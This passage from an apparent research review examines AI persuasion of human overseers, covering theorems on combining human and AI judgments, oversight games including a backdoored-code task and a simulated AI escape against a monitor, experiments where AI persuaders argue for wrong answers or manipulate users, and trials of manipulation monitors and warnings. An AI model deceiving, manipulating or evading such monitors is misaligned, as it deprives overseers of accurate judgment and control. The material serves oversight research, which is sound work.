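Choosing an aid from a different family than the persuader can reduce the errors they share, but in tests by Gorbett and colleagues, picking a more accurate checker mattered more. They had 15 models judge the same claims. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% against 9.8%, and with another way of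 reading the verdicts it was slightly higher. These tests used fixed claims. A persuader that can rehearse against a copy of the aid could find the aid's blind spots, and choosing an aid from a different family might then help more.

### Limits on combining answers

Perhaps a rule could decide whom to believe instead of leaving it to the overseer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study rules that take each party's answer and confidence and produce a team answer. In their model, the human and the AI each receive a noisy signal about the truth. Signals for "yes" and "no" follow two bell curves with the same spread σ and with centres μ₁ and μ₀. The distance between the curves is

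d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ.

Guo and colleagues call d metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be confident when right and unsure when wrong. It matters because a rule can settle a disagreement well only if the party who is right tends to be more confident. A persuader who makes an overseer doubt a correct verdict weakens this ability.

Their main theorem says that there is a threshold for error correlation. Below it, some rule does better than both parties. At or above it, no rule does, however clever. The reason they give is that when errors overlap heavily, the disagreements that remain are mostly cases where both parties are guessing, so their confidence says little about whom to believe. For two equally accurate parties who do barely better than chance, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy, or about 0.5. A further theorem puts bounds on the possible gain:

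D / (2√π × √(1 + D²)) ≤ gain ≤ √(2/π) × √(D × e),

where D is the difference between the two parties' sensitivities and e is the error rate of the better one.

The theory did well on data from people and AI models that had classified the same photographs. A rule combined the answers of each of 4,000 human-AI pairs. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 points over their better member. The other 1,847 gained 0.3 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

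The exact formulas are less convincing. Guo and colleagues say that their threshold formula is exact only near 50% accuracy, yet they also apply the rule of thumb to parties who are right 80% of the time. At 80%, the full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, but no correlation can exceed 1. The lower bound on the gain can also be too high. If the better party is right 90% of the time and D is 2, the formula gives a minimum gain of about 25 percentage points, when only 10 are possible. The evidence from the photographs supports the general claim that overlapping errors limit a team, but these bounds are not reliable enough to certify an actual team.

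Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a limit that doesn't rely on bell curves. Suppose the human and the machine are both calibrated, meaning that claims either one rates 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Any fixed rule for turning their two probabilities into a verdict will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it practically always follows the same party. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to trusting whoever is more confident. Such situations may be rare in ordinary work, but a persuader could look for them.

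The one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party that is completely certain. Peng and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which one party normally decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. For anything more ambitious, the designer needs either two parties whose errors are independent or data on how their errors are related.

Overseers often lack that data because models change so quickly. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI without knowing exactly how good it is. If the AI's estimates have a known minimum relation to the truth and its errors aren't positively correlated with the person's, a cautious rule guarantees an improvement. If the correlation is positive, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, for the guarantee to hold. Byun and Wilder found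 positive correlations between human and AI errors in forecasting and social science. Telling the AI to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlations but did not consistently remove them.

None of these results rules out success in practice. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), combining human and AI answers according to confidence reached 90.3% accuracy, better than either party alone. But when Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations of a similar idea on their oversight questions, the best rule for each configuration did 0.3 points worse, on average, than the better single party. The fact-checkers' unaided accuracy also rose with practice, from 75.1% to 82.7%, and AI assistance that had helped them earlier no longer did. A combination that works therefore needs periodic retesting, even if the AI hasn't changed.

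The theorems of Guo and colleagues and of Peng and colleagues cover pooling finished answers, but not a conversation in which the aid points to evidence the overseer can check, as the monitor did when it mentioned the untested function. In such a conversation, the overseer and the aid might both start out wrong and still end up right.

### Is beating both parties the right aim?

Some philosophers doubt that synergy, also called complementarity, should be the main standard for judging human-AI teams. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) lists four problems with it. It has little theory behind it. It can be measured only once the right answers are known, so it can't help an overseer decide whom to believe before then. It is relative, so a poor reviewer and a poor aid can achieve it by being slightly less bad together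 than either is alone. And it doesn't account for how large the gain is or what it takes to achieve.

One defense of complementarity gives it a smaller role, as evidence that a team's process is reliable. On this view, a patient or a regulator is justified in accepting a team's verdict if a reliable process produced it. A record of beating both the human and the AI supports that conclusion because it shows that each has been correcting the other. Such a record isn't necessary for reliability, since no team can beat a perfect AI, and it isn't sufficient to justify accepting the verdict. The process should also meet the standards of its field and have institutions around it that train people, monitor results and investigate errors.

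In one example, Jack, a mathematics student, uses an unreliable chatbot for his exercises. He asks for alternative calculations and checks them against his textbook, and he and the chatbot often catch each other's mistakes. A classmate who copies Jack's homework has some reason to trust it, though less than if anyone had tested the chatbot properly. In another example, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool already agree on most cases. Working through each case together would improve accuracy slightly but delay trials.

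To weigh such costs, Ferrario and colleagues define

net gain = (error rate of the better party alone − error rate of the team) − λ × cost,

where λ is the smallest improvement that the institution will accept per unit of cost. Suppose an aid alone makes errors in 10% of code reviews and the team in 8%, but the human adds five minutes to each review. If the company wants at least half a percentage point for every extra minute, the net gain is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the human's time is better spent elsewhere.

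This is a sensible defence for stable tasks like reading scans. It is weaker against a persuader, because a good record against last year's persuaders is poor evidence of performance against this year's. Ferrario and colleagues accept that updates to a system can undermine its record. A persuader that manipulates only in important cases would also leave a good record. Regular tests with planted errors and the newest available persuaders would make the record more informative.

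### When the persuader is much stronger

The formula for team accuracy describes one persuader at one point in time. Engels and colleagues used four games between AI overseers and AI opponents to measure how oversight changes as both sides become more capable. They measured a model's general capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

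In Mafia, five villagers (the overseers) try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion and voting. Debate follows the usual procedure, with the judge as the overseer. In Backdoor Code, the opponent alters a program so that it passes its usual tests but fails on a secret input, and the overseer has to notice the change. In Wargames, an AI at an imaginary company tries to escape over five rounds while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third AI narrates and decides whether the first one escaped.

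| Game | Ratings as models became more capable | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both rose, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The overseer's rose, the debaters' stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both rose, the opponent's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The overseer's rose, the opponent's stayed mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column gives the chance that a chain of overseers succeeds. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, until the chain reaches a model rated 400 points above the first. Every check has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and three checks that each succeed 90% of the time give a 73% chance overall. The percentages assume the number of checks that works best for each game, and they generally fall as the gap widens. Debate's 51.7% is only slightly above the 50% a judge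 would score by tossing a coin.

The results in the middle column are more encouraging. In three of the four games, greater capability helped overseers more than their opponents. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable opponents were no better at hiding a working backdoor, only more likely to produce one. Overseers suffer when they are far less capable than their opponents, so an aid may have to be nearly as capable as the persuader to help much.

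The percentages are rough because Engels and colleagues tested models spanning only 274 points and extended straight lines to estimate results at a 400-point gap. They ran most of the games between February and April 2025, with models that are now well behind the best. The opponents were instructed to deceive, and a simulated escape differs from a real one. In Debate, a stronger liar also faced a stronger opponent, so the debaters' flat ratings provide little evidence about a persuader who faces no opponent. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found with newer models that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what it said.

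The biggest limitation is still the lack of human overseers. An AI overseer doesn't get tired or feel deadline pressure, and it can read as fast as its opponent writes. In a chain like this one, a person could do the checking at the first link but would have to trust AI systems for the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

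## Experiments that set AI persuaders against people

In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how people respond to AI persuaders and whether skilled humans can match them. They registered their plans before collecting data. The experiments produced 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 persuadees.

Software matched each persuadee on arrival with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control AI that chatted about a neutral topic. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and the two took turns for up to ten rounds. The researchers didn't tell persuadees whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in these three experiments the researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information.

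The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to professionals. Some of the laypeople had qualified through a four-round online persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had competed at world championships. They could choose their issues and research them beforehand, and each practised persuading about five real participants. Nineteen canvassers from a UK fundraising firm earned £140 an hour, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their career. The experts could also win bonuses of up to £1,000.

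To compare the groups, the researchers fitted a model that in simplified form is

later rating = b × earlier rating + issue + condition + c × previous conversations + persuader + persuadee + error.

The "condition" term measures how much more one kind of persuader moves people than the control chat does. The persuader and persuadee terms keep an unusually skilled debater or an unusually persuadable person from distorting the averages.

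AI led the elite debaters by an estimated 4.6 percentage points across the first three experiments combined, and by 6.0 points in the first experiment, where the two competed directly. It led the canvassers by 5.9 points. No individual human persuader did better than the AI, and human skill varied little. The estimated standard deviation between persuaders of the same class was about 0.7 points, so even a debater two standard deviations above the average would be only about 1.4 points more persuasive than a typical one. Persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions did no better than those who said they relied on facts.

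In the fourth experiment, the people being persuaded could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6p over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The second experiment tried two ways of closing the gap. The researchers gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Separately, they limited an AI to roughly a debater's speed and message length.

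| | Words per message | Delay before a reply | Points behind the unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

Coaching seems to have closed about a third of the gap, from 6.0 points to 4.1, though some of the change may be chance because the two figures come from different experiments. The pooled figure of 4.6 is the wrong starting point for this comparison because it mixes experiments. The constraint reduced the difference between the AI and the coached debaters to 0.0 points.

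Matching the lengths took some care, because models don't reliably write to a word count. If E is the debaters' average message length, M the AI's average so far and p the share of conversations already collected, the researchers set each day's target at

(E − pM) / (1 − p).

With E at 51 words, an AI that had averaged 61 words by the halfway point would get a target of (51 − 30.5) / 0.5 = 41 words for the rest. The lengths therefore match on average but not message by message. The experiment also can't separate the effects of speed and length, because the researchers changed both at once.

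Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for it, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. Persuadees' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only 7.

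These are correlations, since nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else fixed. The researchers also can't say why more claims would persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If so, an aid that reduced 37 claims to the two or three that mattered could help an overseer a lot.

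Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) partly test this account in *Just the Facts*. They had AI argue with people who believed conspiracy theories, and varied the AI's instructions. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.8 points for a version that avoided facts and reasoning. A version told to be brief wrote half as much and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, but they found no evidence that it was weaker than the standard version.

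That isn't quite the contradiction it looks like. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, and going from 37 claims to 12 costs 4.2 points, then the cut that Costello and colleagues made should cost only

4.2 × ln(26.2 / 17.7) / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 1.5 points.

These experiments could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points. Brevity made the AI an estimated 2.7 points more effective, with a 95% interval running from 1.5 points less effective to 6.9 points more. The predicted loss is therefore at the very edge of what the data allow. Facts clearly matter in both sets of experiments, but an additional fact may not add much when the AI has already given many.

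### Checking claims as they arrive

Someone who tries to check an AI's claims during the conversation has little time for each one. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out at

(14 × 60 seconds) / 37 ≈ 23 seconds per claim.

The real interval between claims was probably shorter, because the 14-minute median includes conversations with human persuaders, who took about a minute and a half over each reply. The claims also arrive several at a time. With a median of six turns, each AI reply would contain about six claims.

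If a human fact-checker needs two minutes per claim, they can check 7 of the 37 claims in 14 minutes, so a single false claim has a 19% chance of being checked. If the AI made only 12 claims in that time, the chance would be 58%. An AI checker could look up all 37 at once, but if it wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent, a conversation in which every claim is true has an 85% chance (1 − 0.95³⁷) of setting off at least one false alarm. The overseer has to read these alarms while reading the persuader's next 294 words.

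The rate will differ by model and counting method. In another persuasion experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the median conversation contained 7 claims, few enough that a person might be able to check them by hand.

An organisation could also limit the length and speed of its AI agent's messages. The bank in the payment-software example could require the coding agent to give its three best reasons and then wait. This might be the most practical lesson of the throttling experiment, though the constrained AI still persuaded people as well as a coached world-class debater did. A limit would also shorten honest explanations.

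Without a checker, persuadees were bad at telling true claims from false ones. False claims barely correlated with a sense of being lied to (0.05). They were associated with a feeling of having learned a lot just as strongly as true claims were, and with persuasion about as strongly.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This is somewhat reassuring about political opinion but hardly at all about oversight, since the bank would have released its software months before. An overseer can often sleep on a decision, so it would be more useful to know how much of the effect wears off overnight, but the researchers took no measurements between the end of the conversation and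 the follow-up months later.

### When the persuader argues for a wrong answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how often persuaders lead people into error. Each of 888 quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with either a human persuader, who earned money for winning them over, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

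Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4%, and when it argued for a wrong one, accuracy fell to 55.1%. Human persuaders had a smaller effect, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude recommended it and 35% of the time when a human persuader did.

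These numbers allow a rough estimate of how honest an AI must be before it is worth listening to. Let s be the share of questions on which it argues for the truth. Talking to it does more good than harm if

12.2 × s > 15.1 × (1 − s),

so s has to be above about 55%. In a follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3, truthful arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points and false ones lowered it by 17.5, and the same sum gives 68%. People might well respond differently to an AI that lied less often than half the time, as these did. The sum also treats every question as equally important.

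Encouragingly, Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz by about a point with each question, from about 13 points to roughly 4 by the tenth. Nearly all of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers, where its success rate fell by 1.6 points per question. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its recommendations 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop when quiz takers resisted a human persuader in the same way.

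So people can learn to discount an AI that misleads them, at least when it does so on half of the questions and they know some of the answers. Liu and colleagues didn't plan this analysis in advance, and ten questions are too few to show where the decline would stop.

Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", than people did, and this accounted for part of its advantage even after the researchers adjusted for how much it wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern in newer models and found that they used fewer such words than people did. An aid that flags overconfident language might have worked on the older model and missed the newer ones.

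### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied more directly how a persuader's track record affects its influence. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. During the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others got no feedback.

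The table gives the percentage who ended up adopting the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's view on the fifth question | Feedback | Advisor right four times | Advisor wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

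A bad record made the AI less persuasive only when participants had feedback. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people as well as one that had been right every time (the gap between 38% and 48% in the last row is small enough to be chance). Even with feedback, people who were unsure of an answer went along with the failed advisor 61% of the time, whereas about 40% might have switched by chance. In a survey after the last conversation, the same people rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. If they already distrusted it during that conversation, they followed it anyway. Telling overseers to be careful may not prevent this kind of over-reliance.

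Participants also couldn't tell an advisor that was making mistakes from one that was trying to mislead them. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong advisor rated the two explanations almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the researchers had instructed the advisor to mislead. An overseer who can't tell the difference might send a hostile agent's work back for correction when the agent should be shut down.

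A good record also had a strong effect. In a fourth experiment, in which everyone got feedback, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question, 90% of people adopted GPT-5's answer if it had been right four times, against 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, not a clear difference. But the AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI starts high and that bad experiences lower it. This partly fits the earlier story about a politician and an AI adviser, except that the politician wouldn't have needed months of good advice to become vulnerable.

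### Whether true claims have an advantage

The case for debate relies on lies being harder to defend than the truth. These experiments had no opposing debater to expose a lie, so they test only whether people notice on their own when an AI's argument is false. Jones and colleagues found that this depends on how confident people already are in their answer. Combining conversations from all four experiments in which the AI's record couldn't affect the result, they found that the AI won 81% of disagreements when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The estimated advantage of true claims was about 1 point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident.

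Confidence is a poor safeguard, however, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask an AI about things they are unsure of, and in those cases true claims had almost no advantage over false ones. In the fourth experiment, human advisors won 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones, a gap of 32 points. GPT-5 won 78% and 63%, a gap of 15 points. The sample was too small to establish that the gaps differ. If they do, the advantage of truth may shrink as persuaders improve.

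GPT-4.5 occasionally conceded, mostly when it had to defend a false answer. On the questions kept for the fourth experiment, it had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended one. GPT-5 didn't concede once in 702 conversations. This gives overseers less reason to hope that a persuader will eventually concede under questioning.

The transcripts are more encouraging about aids. When the AI had to argue for a false answer, it made at least one outright false statement in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% when it argued for a true one. Persuaders, human or AI, almost never relied only on statements that were misleading but technically true. A good fact-checker would therefore have had something to catch in nearly every dishonest conversation. Misleading statements would be harder to catch. When two of the researchers independently marked which conversations contained them, their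 agreement was only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The questions in these experiments also had settled answers, and a persuader with more room to choose its evidence might not have to say anything false.

Participants with more expertise in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which might be useful when choosing overseers, though the effect was only about 4 points per standard deviation.

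### How far persuadees resemble overseers

The people being persuaded in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, whereas an overseer has a duty to be right and may know the field well. These differences may not make overseers much harder to fool, since the quiz takers of Liu and colleagues lost money when they were wrong and Claude still lowered their accuracy by 15 points. Jones and colleagues offered no reward for correct answers and mostly recruited undergraduates at one US university, so the very high persuasion rates they found are probably a worse guide to how professional reviewers would respond.

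Overseers also usually know that they are dealing with an AI, which could make them easier to persuade. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were chatting with a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. Knowing that the AI is trying to persuade them may help overseers more than knowing that it is an AI, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive.

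The comparison with human experts is limited because the interface slowed the human persuaders by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, and none of them knew the persuadees personally. Earlier research was less one-sided. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis that found AI and people about equally persuasive on average. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI's lead over professionals probably doesn't extend beyond the laboratory.

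The coaching result doesn't show whether assisted overseers can keep pace with AI persuaders. Practice and feedback didn't make debaters as persuasive as an AI, but that leaves open whether they would help someone spot a bad argument. Debaters also used the tool only before the conversations, and the people judging the AI's arguments had no help. A competent overseer would start by looking things up, but Liu and colleagues banned web searches and AI tools, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to looking something up.

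## Trials of warnings and monitors during a conversation

The people who judged the AI's arguments in those experiments had no help. In other trials, researchers have given people a warning, training or a monitor, and measured how much an AI persuader still influenced them.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports the largest reduction. Its 488 US participants each chose a topic they might ask an AI for advice on and discussed it with a chatbot that had a hidden, harmful aim. For example, someone who asked about managing money might get a chatbot that nudged them toward high-risk decisions. The chatbot could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also had an interface called DISARM.

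For the first three replies, DISARM shows nothing. Then a notice appears in the middle of the screen, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags appear under any earlier replies that used a tactic. After that the interface works at three levels:

1. A small tag under a reply gives the type of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social.
2. Clicking on the reply highlights the manipulative phrase, with the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it may be working on the reader and the hidden aim it may serve.
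3. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, tracks the share of replies that used a tactic and lists the tactics and hidden aims so far.

Participants without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less. The 95% interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

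In the group with DISARM, 40% of participants' messages showed no resistance, fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 1% asked for sources or proof. Participants who resisted less also tended to move further toward the chatbot's position, but this may be because people who were hard to persuade argued more.

Two features of the design probably make DISARM look better than it is. The researchers instructed the chatbot to back off when a participant resisted, so any resistance that the tags provoked also reduced the manipulation. And every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, so nobody could lose out by distrusting an honest one.

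### Tags from the persuader's own plan

A more serious problem is that DISARM took its tags from the chatbot's own plan. The chatbot wrote this plan before each reply, committing to at most one tactic and one hidden aim. The researchers call this an oracle design, and they chose it to test the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector. An overseer facing a real persuader wouldn't have the plan, so a monitor would have to infer the tactics from the conversation.

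The researchers tried to label the replies but gave up. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.352 and 0.486. A language model's labels agreed much less with the human labels, with a kappa between 0.010 and 0.106.

Kappa (κ) measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each used each label as many times as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), two people checked 150 chatbot messages for manipulation and agreed on 90.7% of them. Each marked 47 messages as manipulative, so random marking would have produced about 57% agreement. Kappa is therefore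 (0.907 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570), or about 0.78.

The language model's score is poor. If half of the replies were manipulative and the model flagged half of all replies, chance alone would produce 50% agreement with the human on a yes-or-no label. A kappa of 0.106 would then mean about 55% agreement, and 0.010 would mean 50.5%.

The model's poor performance is partly due to the task itself. If two careful people disagree about which replies are manipulative, no detector can match both. The DISARM researchers had also made their chatbot subtler, after volunteers in an early version spotted the manipulation unaided. The kappa of 0.78 came from much cruder messages, including some in which a chatbot claimed to remember the smell of bread. A persuader trying to avoid detection will presumably be subtle, and human judgments of subtle manipulation are an unreliable standard for evaluating a monitor.

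A monitor may also need to see more than the conversation. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) found that AI judges were generally good at catching slanted answers to factual questions when they had the source material, but failed without it. In the payment-software example, a monitor that reads only the chat could tag the remark about tomorrow's release as pressure, but it would have to see the tests to discover that they never run the function.

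### A monitor that makes mistakes

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a system with a working detector. They assigned 150 people to five groups of 30. Everyone planned a week in Paris with a chatbot and then researched a work presentation on social media. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages followed instructions to manipulate the user by flattering them, favouring one brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in an unrequested topic or encouraging something harmful. Each of these messages led to a choice, and the researchers counted how often people went along with the chatbot.

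A separate AI model read every message. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, and a prompt showed the suspected type and a question for the user to think about. One group could dismiss this "just-in-time" warning with a click, while another had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups got no warnings but read a briefing on the five types of manipulation beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

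| Group | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Just-in-time warning | 53.7% |
| Just-in-time warning and written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning had a statistically significant effect, an 18-point drop. With 30 people per group, the size of the drop is uncertain, and the spread of the scores implies a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 28 points. The researchers had predicted that the warning with a written reply would work best, because making people stop and think has reduced over-reliance in some one-off decisions. The written reply gave no clear benefit and may even have made the warning less effective, but the 9-point difference between the two kinds of warning could be chance. The 6-point difference between the dismissible warning and the briefing could also be chance, so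 the trial doesn't establish that a warning during the conversation works better than a briefing beforehand.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had picked the detector from nine candidates because its verdicts matched the script on 92% of messages in a small test. During the experiment, its verdicts matched on about 80%. The top score in a small test tends to exaggerate a detector's quality because luck usually contributes to it.

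In the group with dismissible warnings, the average participant got a warning on 8.7 of the ten scripted manipulations and on 4.1 of the 18 unscripted messages, so nearly a third of the warnings were on unscripted messages. Some of these may have caught unplanned manipulation, but human checkers found it in only about 2% of the unscripted messages, so most were probably false alarms. It's encouraging that the warnings worked despite this.

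The harm from false alarms is harder to judge. The compliance figures cover only the choices that the chatbot was trying to steer, so they don't show whether people also turned down good suggestions after a false alarm. Going along with the chatbot wasn't always a mistake, either. For eight of the ten manipulations, participants accepted or declined a suggestion, and a suggestion that comes with flattery can still be a good one. The clearest evidence that a warning helped people avoid a worse option is from a choice between two Paris hotels, where the chatbot favoured the one with the lower rating and the higher price. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those with the dismissible warning.

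### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Throughout both tasks, participants could click an icon to flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 120 of the 150 flagged none of the scripted manipulations. The dismissible warning changed people's choices but didn't measurably change how much manipulation they noticed. Those who got it flagged 4.3% of the scripted manipulations on average, against 3.7% for people without help, and when asked afterwards, they didn't rate manipulation as more present.

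Participants may have flagged few messages because flagging took an extra click in the middle of a task, and because those who could already see the barking-dog warning had little reason to report the same message. But this doesn't explain their ratings afterwards. Noticing manipulation didn't reliably protect people either. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more than any other type of manipulation, at 14%, yet followed the attached suggestion 73% of the time.

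Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found a similar split in a larger study. They had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the catalogue counted as sponsored. After choosing, participants reported whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

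| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The 17.9% is low mainly because few people suspected anything. Only 22.3% of the people in that group noticed any bias, but those who did were right about 80.1% of the books they said the chatbot was promoting. Multiplying the two rates gives 17.9%.

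The labels and warning doubled detection accuracy but lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot hid its intent, fewer people detected the promotion, but fewer chose a sponsored book. By chance alone, 20% of choices would have been sponsored books, so hiding its intent halved the chatbot's influence, from about 41 points above chance to 21. A monitor that a persuader can evade may still be useful if evading it makes the persuader that much less effective. Even so, the chatbot that hid its intent got people to choose sponsored books twice as often as they would have by chance.

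The main reason people notice persuasion without resisting it may be that recognising a sales pitch doesn't tell them whether the product is any good. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others, and a reader who saw through the pitch could sensibly choose one anyway. An overseer has a similar problem. A "social pressure" tag under the coding agent's message gives the reviewer a reason to be suspicious, but the function may work perfectly well. Earlier research on misinformation, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, is consistent with this. Across five studies with 7,286 people, training against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but they became better at judging what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

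A monitor's note that the tests never run the function is more useful than a tag because the reviewer can check it. None of these trials tested such notes.

### Warnings and training beforehand

A warning given before the conversation needs no detector. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) wrote a single paragraph for people to read before they talked politics with an AI. In it, they explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

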